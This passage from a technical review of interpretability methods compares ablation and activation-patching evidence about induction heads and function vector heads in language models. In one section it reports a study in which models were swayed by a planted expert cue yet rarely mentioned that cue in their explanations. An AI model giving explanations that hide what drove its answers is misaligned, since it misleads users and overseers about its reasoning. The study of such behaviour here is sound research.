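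The evidence is also narrow. It comes mainly from a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components whose weights link them to words for truth or falsehood. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could study followed the rule, all seven as counterweights. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads contributed more as more name-movers were removed. But with only three name-movers to remove, there are too few steps to distinguish a linear increase from a threshold.

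The paper's title is also too strong. A neuron's activation is a single number, so any replacement must lie between the two normal values or beyond them. A head's output is a vector with many dimensions, and neither zero nor the average has to lie on the line between two of its normal outputs. But the practical lesson still applies to heads. Two ablations of the same head can differ greatly in strength, so comparing their effects can be misleading.

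### When removal does too much damage

Ablation can also make a head look more important than it is. Rushing and Nanda warn that it may put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and training does not shape the model's behavior in such states. For example, a head might add a constant amount that keeps an MLP neuron inactive. Zero ablation would activate the neuron on every text and harm the predictions, although the head carried no information. Mean ablation avoids this problem by keeping the constant amount. Resample ablation keeps the outputs realistic but can insert wrong information, because a head that promotes "Dursley" on one text may promote "London" on another. The damage then comes partly from the inserted information.

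A simple control is to remove the same number of other heads. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They grouped random tokens into fixed chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in shuffled order. The token after "c" depends on the chunk, so the model needs more context than the current token to predict it. In harder sequences, the chunks also formed larger repeating groups.

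When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads at once, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect, so the drop in performance was not simply due to the number of heads removed. Removing all the induction heads together also avoids the problem Singh and colleagues found, where the remaining induction heads compensate for one that is removed.

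This is strong evidence that these models depend on induction heads for this task. But the task consists entirely of repeated patterns, which induction heads are best at predicting, so the result is weaker evidence about in-context learning on ordinary text. Removing random heads may also have been a weak control. If induction heads tend to have larger outputs, for instance, removing them would disturb later layers more than removing random heads would, on any task.

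Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in GPT-2 small. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt the task and changed the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, which ranked no better than chance. It would be valuable to run a similar control for induction heads by removing other heads that raise the overall loss by the same amount and checking whether in-context learning suffers less.

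### When removing an MLP does as much harm

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) also compared heads with other parts of the network. The study removed the strongest induction head from each of several small models and compared the effect on copying repeated sequences with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head had a significantly larger effect in one OPT model and two Pythia models, each with a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads (1/25). In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant.

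Saldaña Ulloa then removed the MLP from the same layer as the induction head, which did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP lowered it by 2.16. The larger drop does not make the MLP a better candidate for the mechanism, because an MLP layer has many times more parameters than a single head, and removing it could disrupt almost anything the model does. Saldaña Ulloa sensibly concludes only that induction heads play a causal role in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

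The weak results in GPT-2 are also hard to interpret. The strongest induction head may not matter much there, or other induction heads may compensate when it is removed. Saldaña Ulloa removed only one head from each model, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Removing all the induction heads, as Saanum and colleagues did, would help.

One way to rule out general damage from removing a head is to measure an ability that the head should not affect. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better Pythia-160M predicted real words than impossible strings of letters. Removing the strongest induction head clearly harmed copying but barely changed this advantage, which went from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte.

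### What a drop in performance supports

An ablation with suitable controls is evidence that certain heads contribute to a capability in the model tested, on the measure used. Ablations gave Olsson and colleagues good evidence that induction heads contribute most of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. These ablations are not direct evidence about large models or few-shot accuracy.

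Removing a head gives stronger evidence when it shows that the head contributes than when it suggests that the head doesn't. If removing a head does clearly more damage than removing well-matched alternatives, chance and general damage to the model are unlikely to explain the difference. But a head whose removal does no damage may still contribute a lot in the intact model, as Head 3 did. Estimating how much a whole group of heads contributes requires removing them together, and ideally also testing how well the group performs when the other heads are switched off.

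Ablation removes everything a head does, so it may also overstate how much the head contributes through induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of this in two-layer attention-only models, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood's researchers kept what the head copies but replaced its attention with a simple rule that let it attend only to the first token and to tokens that exactly followed an earlier copy of the current one. This reversed about 65 per cent of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens as well recovered another 10 per cent. About a quarter of the increase therefore came from something that these rules do not describe.

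The effect of removing a head is harder to interpret when the head belongs to two mechanisms. If an induction head also helps to encode the task, removing it would disable both functions, and researchers could not tell from the drop in few-shot accuracy which one the model needed. They have to separate the overlapping heads first.

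## Testing two rival mechanisms against each other

Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate induction from task encoding by comparing induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. Their results explain several disagreements in earlier research, although the comparison was not entirely even.

### How researchers find function vector heads

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with their capitals and ends with "Egypt:". To answer "Cairo", the model has to work out from the examples that the task is to name the capital. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested each attention head on each of several tasks to find the heads that carry this information.

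1. They ran the model on prompts with correct examples and averaged the head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "Greece" might be paired with "Beijing" and the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced the head's output with the average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

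function vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.15, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. Its overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks. Even the best heads score low. The highest score in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was about 0.053.

Todd and colleagues then summed the average outputs of GPT-J's ten best heads on a task and called the result a function vector. When they added it to the residual stream at the end of a prompt with no examples, GPT-J often performed the task anyway. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for antonyms also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences, so it does not depend on the question-and-answer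 format.

On few-shot prompts, function vector heads look a lot like induction heads because they attend mostly to the answers in the examples. On repeated random tokens, many of them no longer behave like induction heads. Only three of the ten function vector heads in GPT-J had high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56).

### Separate heads with correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They treated the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy.

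In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

The low overlap is partly a result of the strict cut-off. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia-6.9B, has about 20 in each group. If the two scores were unrelated, the expected number of heads in both groups would be

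20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4

An overlap of 5 to 15 per cent would mean one to three shared heads, which is more than chance would predict. In the smallest models, each group has only one to three heads, so finding no overlap there means little.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt began with plain ablations. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores, by replacing each head's output with its average. Few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. By itself, this would suggest that induction heads are important for few-shot learning.

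Removing the heads with the highest function vector scores did more damage, especially in larger models. The difference between the two ablations shrank as the number of removed heads grew, but so did the difference between the two lists of heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion. In a model with 1,024 heads, removing 50 induction heads this way works as follows:

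1. Rank all the heads by induction score.
2. Cross out the 20 heads with the highest function vector scores, wherever they appear in the ranking.
3. Remove the first 50 heads that remain.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing 50 random heads.

The reverse test removes function vector heads and spares the top 20 induction heads.

With the overlapping heads excluded, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the apparent effect of induction heads came from the few that also had high function vector scores.

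The exclusion is incomplete because it spares only the top 2 per cent. Some of the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed probably still had fairly high function vector scores, which should have made induction heads look more important. This strengthens the finding that induction heads mattered no more than random heads. But some of the function vector heads they removed probably also did some induction, which weakens the finding about function vector heads.

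A bigger problem is that the function vector score already measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures where a head attends on random text. Heads chosen for their effect on 26 few-shot tasks are likely to matter on 19 similar ones, whatever their mechanism, so the success of function vector heads is less surprising than it seems. This problem does not affect the result for induction heads.

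Removing a group of components can also have a small effect because large effects within the group cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labelled pairs of numbers. Some of the heads that responded to the examples' labels supported the correct answer ("writers"), and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). In one test, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both had almost no effect.

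Yin and Steinhardt's function vector score is higher for heads that help, so most of Wang's cancellers would not count as function vector heads. But a group of induction heads could include both helpful and harmful ones, because prefix matching measures only attention. It is unclear how common this is on easier tasks, because Wang's models chose the right one of two labels only 55 to 61 per cent of the time, and one group of cancellers helped when the task was to produce antonyms.

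### The ranking changes with the measure

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead, the order reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads, even with exclusion. The gap narrowed as models got larger.

Neither kind of head mattered clearly more than random heads in models with fewer than 160 million parameters. This fits poorly with the 2022 ablations, in which induction heads mattered most in small models, but the methods differed. Olsson and colleagues mainly froze the attention patterns and did not exclude any heads, and their clearest results came from models without MLP layers.

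A more recent experiment helps explain the reversal. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion on an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and on two less common models described below. They also measured how much the loss rose at each position in a passage. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

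If removing heads raises loss equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, the token-loss difference does not change. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing the 9 per cent of heads with the highest function vector scores raised loss more than removing as many induction heads, even late in the passage. Function vector heads therefore matter for predicting ordinary text as well as for few-shot tasks, but the token-loss difference leaves out most of their contribution.

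Few-shot performance and the token-loss difference can also move in opposite directions during training. In the 3-billion-parameter models that Kapl and colleagues trained, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference fell. The difference fell because predictions improved more at early positions than at later ones. A researcher who used it to measure few-shot ability would have wrongly concluded that this ability was declining.

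Induction heads could produce most of the token-loss difference, as Olsson and colleagues claim, and still contribute little to few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt claim. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict between their findings and earlier ones mainly to the choice of measure.

### The case for induction heads in few-shot learning

The choice of measure does not explain every conflict. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured few-shot accuracy and still found that induction heads mattered a great deal in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

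In one of their tasks, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. No example began with the same word as the question, so the model could not solve the second task by matching identical words.

Crosbie and Shutova took the 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50.

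| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Removing 1 per cent of Llama's heads, about ten, lowered its accuracy on the letter task to 59.7 per cent. Removing heads also affected ordinary language tasks. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8 per cent of the benefit of examples, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. In most of these tasks, the ablation reduced accuracy more with ten examples than with none, so the damage was not just a general loss of ability.

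The fourth column of the table shows the results of a more selective intervention, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For example, the colon at the end of a prompt could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, at least on the letter task, and in InternLM2 it did more. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads contribute through induction.

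Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest three confounds to check for in an experiment like this:

- **Overlapping mechanisms.** Crosbie and Shutova did not spare heads with high function vector scores, so this confound remains. Blocking attention does not remove it, because function vector heads also attend to the labels in the examples. The intervention would have disabled them too.
- **A measure that tracks something else.** This does not apply, because they measured few-shot accuracy directly.
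- **Model size.** In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened in larger models. But both of Crosbie and Shutova's models were larger than any of these, so size would make their result harder to explain.

Yin and Steinhardt's plain ablations, like Crosbie and Shutova's ablations, made induction heads look more important than random ones, but the two teams explain this result differently. Overlap is a plausible explanation, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test it on Crosbie and Shutova's models or tasks.

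The type of task could matter as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label is normally somewhere in the prompt, so a head that finds and copies the right label can be very useful. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that the prompt does not contain, such as a translation. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) also reports that removing induction heads severely reduces accuracy on tasks with labelled examples. Saanum and colleagues' repeated-pattern task depended heavily on induction heads too. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's ablations with exclusion would show whether induction heads matter on label tasks in their own right.

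Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their method cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. Their evidence from models of realistic size supports an important role for heads that score highly on prefix matching, but it does not establish how much of that role is due to induction.

Results on the two measures are also easily mistaken for confirmation of each other. Chen and colleagues changed the training data, found that the token-loss difference moved with induction heads, and said that this agreed with Crosbie and Shutova's few-shot result. Both findings may be correct, but neither is evidence for the other.

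### From induction heads to function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training. With so few checkpoints, these step numbers are approximate.

Many of the heads that ended up as function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They offer two conjectures about why.

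The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. A model learns the simpler mechanism first, builds the more useful one from it, and then partly stops using the original. This fits the order of events and the decline in induction scores, but it does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention is split between the two, even if it could still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads without high induction scores still damages few-shot accuracy. But they spared only the top 2 per cent of induction heads. Many of the heads they removed may have done some induction, so the ablations do not rule out the conjecture.

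The evidence for both conjectures is correlational. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the scores during training but did not test how preventing one kind of head from forming affects the other. Şahin and colleagues later found that their HAPAX models developed function vector heads even though training discouraged copying, which counts against the idea that these heads need a normal induction phase first.

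Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads were strong. To explain this, Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the early improvement and function vector heads to the later gains. This is plausible, but they ran their ablations only on finished models. Running the same ablations on early checkpoints would test their explanation directly.

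The evidence for an effect of model size is also partly correlational. The ablations are causal evidence about each model, but the 12 models differ in more than size. For example, Pythia-1B has 128 large attention heads, while Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 much smaller ones, so removing 2 per cent of the heads is not the same intervention in both. Function vector scores also did not rise consistently with size.

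### Whether the mechanisms are really rivals

Function vector heads might themselves perform a more abstract kind of induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. It also notes that other researchers call function vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because they appear to continue patterns of abstract variables, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are.

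*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this connection in Gemma 2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Adding a rule's function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent for the ABA rule and from 11 to 89 per cent for the ABB rule. Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy to 0.5 per cent.

The next test removed the seven symbolic induction heads while adding the function vector. If the vector supplies what these heads normally compute, the model should no longer need them. Accuracy stayed at 89 per cent for ABB but fell to 65 per cent for ABA, so the vector could replace the heads completely for one rule and partly for the other. This is good evidence of a link between the vector and the heads, but only for two simple rules in one model.

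The 2022 hypothesis from Olsson and colleagues also included circuits that match similar items, not just identical ones. Yin and Steinhardt's result is strong evidence that heads which score highly on literal copying are not the main source of few-shot accuracy in the larger models they tested. It is weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis, because the function vector heads could be doing the looser kind of matching. The broader hypothesis is also harder to test, since almost any head that uses examples to find an answer could count as performing loose induction.

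### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how researchers build a model. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues compared three models with the same final depth, trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- **An ordinary model** with 36 separate layers from the start.
- **A grown model** that started with four layers. During training, the researchers repeatedly copied the middle four layers until there were 36. Each copy then learned independently.
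- **A looped model** with 28 layers, eight of which run twice on every input. The two passes use the same weights.

The ordinary and grown models had about 3 billion parameters, and the looped model had about 2.45 billion. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's main findings in models they did not study.

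However, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of the heads, starting with those with the highest induction scores but sparing the top function vector heads, both measures fell further in these two models. Late in a passage, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for predicting the next token, the reverse of the ordinary model's result.

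Copying layers probably explains the grown model's strong induction heads, because it multiplied a mechanism that the model had learned early. The 12 strongest heads descended from only four in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two heads that were already strong before the first round of copying.

The looped model is harder to explain in this way. Its top heads ended with an average prefix-matching score close to that of the ordinary model's top heads, but the looped model depended more on them. As in Sabry and Belz's experiments, a circuit's strength on a diagnostic test did not show how much the model needed it.

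Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of these differences. If the differences hold up, the share of in-context learning that comes from induction heads varies even among language models of the same depth trained on the same text.

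## Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching can reveal what information a component carries, whereas ablation only measures what the model loses without it. Researchers replace the component's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the two prompts differ in one respect, and the swap changes the model's answer in the way that difference predicts, the component probably carries information about that difference.

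### One pair of prompts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used swaps like this to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, the task in which researchers later measured self-repair. Here are two such prompts:

- **Prompt A:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **Prompt B:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

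The prompts differ only in which name comes first, and the right answer to both is "Mary". The researchers took the outputs of four attention heads on prompts like B and inserted them into runs on prompts like A. The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −0.99 on average, so the model now preferred "John", the wrong answer to both prompts.

This happens because these heads carry the position of the repeated name. The name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, use this information to avoid copying the name at that position. The repeated name comes first in prompt B, so after the swap the name-mover heads avoid the first name in prompt A, "Mary", and copy "John".

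Removing the four heads could show that they matter, but not that they carry a position. The effect of a swap is also harder to dismiss as general damage, which might push the model's preference towards zero but would not usually produce a preference for the other name.

The heads also carry the identity of the repeated name. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from prompts that changed the position, the name or both. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

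| Repeated name in the second prompt | Same position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N

P is 1 for the same position and −1 for the opposite one. N is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. The formula's predictions are slightly too low in all six cases, which suggests that something outside these heads adds a small, constant preference for the right name.

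The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them pass the usual tests for induction heads, but the circuit uses their output at the second "John" to locate the first "John", not to predict the next token. An induction head can therefore contribute to a task without copying. Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of these two heads together with those of two heads that detect repeated tokens. Changing the position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of swapping the four later heads, while changing only the name had less than 8 per cent.

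### From a changed answer to a mechanism

A swap that changes the answer identifies a mechanism only if the assumptions listed by Lin and Liu hold: no causal routes are missing, the swap activates no dormant routes, and the metric is suitable.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit covered all the routes. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so this test cannot detect missing routes.

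They therefore used a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit includes every route, both should then perform about equally badly. This held when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is evidently missing something. It also leaves the MLP layers unexplained, although removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

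Swapping one component at a time can also miss interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how many kinds of interaction this leaves undetected in an idealised case. Suppose that x and y are the changes in two components' outputs, and that their joint effect is a cubic formula. It has ten possible terms:

1, x, x², x³, y, y², y³, xy, x²y, xy²

The last three are zero unless both components change, so swapping one component at a time cannot detect 30 per cent of the terms. With five components, it misses 40 of 56 terms, or 71.4 per cent. These percentages reflect the number of possible interactions, not their strength in a real model. Even so, an explanation could fit the result of every swap of one component and still fail when two components change together.

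### A dormant route

A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers often swap only the part of its activation that lies along one direction:

new activation = b + (v·a − v·b) × v

Here b is the activation in the current run, a is the activation in the other run, and v is a unit vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

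Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Unit 3 does the copying. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and try to make it output 5 by swapping in activations from a run on 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the run on 1 and (5, 0, 5) in the run on 5. Swapping unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

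Now suppose we swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes units 1 and 2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), with unit 3 unchanged, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. Because unit 1 differs between the two runs, the swap gives unit 2 a value that no input would produce.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find the direction that best switched the model's answer between prompts like A and B. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect. In the MLP layer, this is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that does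 not affect the name-mover heads' queries.

| Part swapped | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

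Swapping all of the MLP layer's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping them along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that should not matter eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that the layer learned to represent the position.

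### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information.

They first argue that the test would reject even the direction of unit 3 in the toy network, (0, 0, 1). Removing its ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect.

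The swap formula needs a direction of length 1, but the remaining vector in this calculation has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it weakens it, because the output becomes 5 and unit 3 passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction passes too, because this network has only one output and both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it there. The example is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions and different directions usually leave different remainders.

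Both teams agree that the toy network has no uniquely correct description. Makelov and colleagues note that if its hidden units were described in rotated coordinates, the illusory direction would be the faithful one. They argue that this is less of a concern in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The second objection is about the metric. Wu and colleagues say that finding a direction that switches only 4.2 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing. They point out that the logit difference can fall by about half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size could together switch the answer.

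The logit difference seems better for measuring partial contributions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on single heads in the key attention layer, each head switched 0 per cent of answers, although the layer's combined output switched about 48 per cent. A score of zero on their metric therefore does not mean that a head contributes nothing.

Their third objection is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may work only for that pair and reveals little about how the model stores facts. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its tests used new names and sentences.

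Much of the dispute arises because researchers have different goals. A direction that controls a model's answer is useful to researchers who only want that control, whatever pathway it acts through. Explaining how the model normally produces the answer also requires evidence that the pathway is active without the swap. If swapping activations along a direction works much better than swapping the whole component, researchers have reason to suspect that the pathway is normally inactive.

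### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Even perfect results from swaps may not identify one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways:

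- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's internal variables. A match was perfect if swapping the neurons' values always had the same effect as swapping the variable in the algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

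As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

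These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a varied set of prompts would rule out more explanations than those four can. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it is found in a different set of neurons. But they are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

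They acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network. Uniqueness does matter for the hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning. If two circuits with different heads passed the same tests, they could imply that induction heads produce different shares of in-context learning.

### Controls for a specific variable

A swap can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the information that interests the researcher. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends swapping unrelated states as a control. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh, in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), proposed a stricter standard that separates four claims about a variable:

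- It is **present** if researchers can read it from the model's activations.
- It is **attributed** if a few components seem to carry most of its effect.
- It is **perturbable** if changing activations at some site changes the output.
- It is **causally used** if the output depends on the variable's own value.

None of the first three claims implies the last. To support it, researchers need a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable. The evidence is then the difference between the two effects:

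specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh applied this to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanations used the cue anyway.

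Eftekharizadeh found that adding controls weakened three kinds of evidence that had looked promising. On one set of questions, the most important components carried 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind, but on another set the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. Inserting activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage moved the output by 0.194 when they carried the original cue and by 0.189 when they carried a different one, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had chosen.

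The third kind of evidence was a direction that encoded the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction predicted held-out differences between cues very well (R² = 0.955), and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels and fitted another direction in the same way. This second direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so the evidence did not meet the standard, which required confidence that the share was below half. Comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed this problem.

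A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one test, but the intervention on the cue changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, which could itself explain the larger effect. The design also cannot separate the expert's choice from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

Despite these failures, the explanations may still depend on the cue. The largest effect was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself, and the model could use the cue through a route that these interventions missed. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that causal use is "not established". The control was also an imperfect match, because scrambling the labels changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared.

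The experiments on names in GPT-2 small give stronger evidence in this kind of comparison. When Wang and colleagues swapped the activations of the induction and repeated-token heads between runs, changing the position mattered but changing the name hardly did. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that difference.

### Transplants between checkpoints

In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin used swaps and other interventions to study a temporary failure in Pythia models. They reported that, for a period early in training, the models give the repeated name in the task about Mary and John a higher probability than the right name. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher probability on only 31.7 per cent of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period.

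They first swapped the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. At the point where this had the largest effect, it raised the logit difference by 0.953. Replacing the residual stream with a random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920. Since destroying the information worked almost as well as changing it, the swap showed where the model carried information that lowered the logit difference, but not what that information was.

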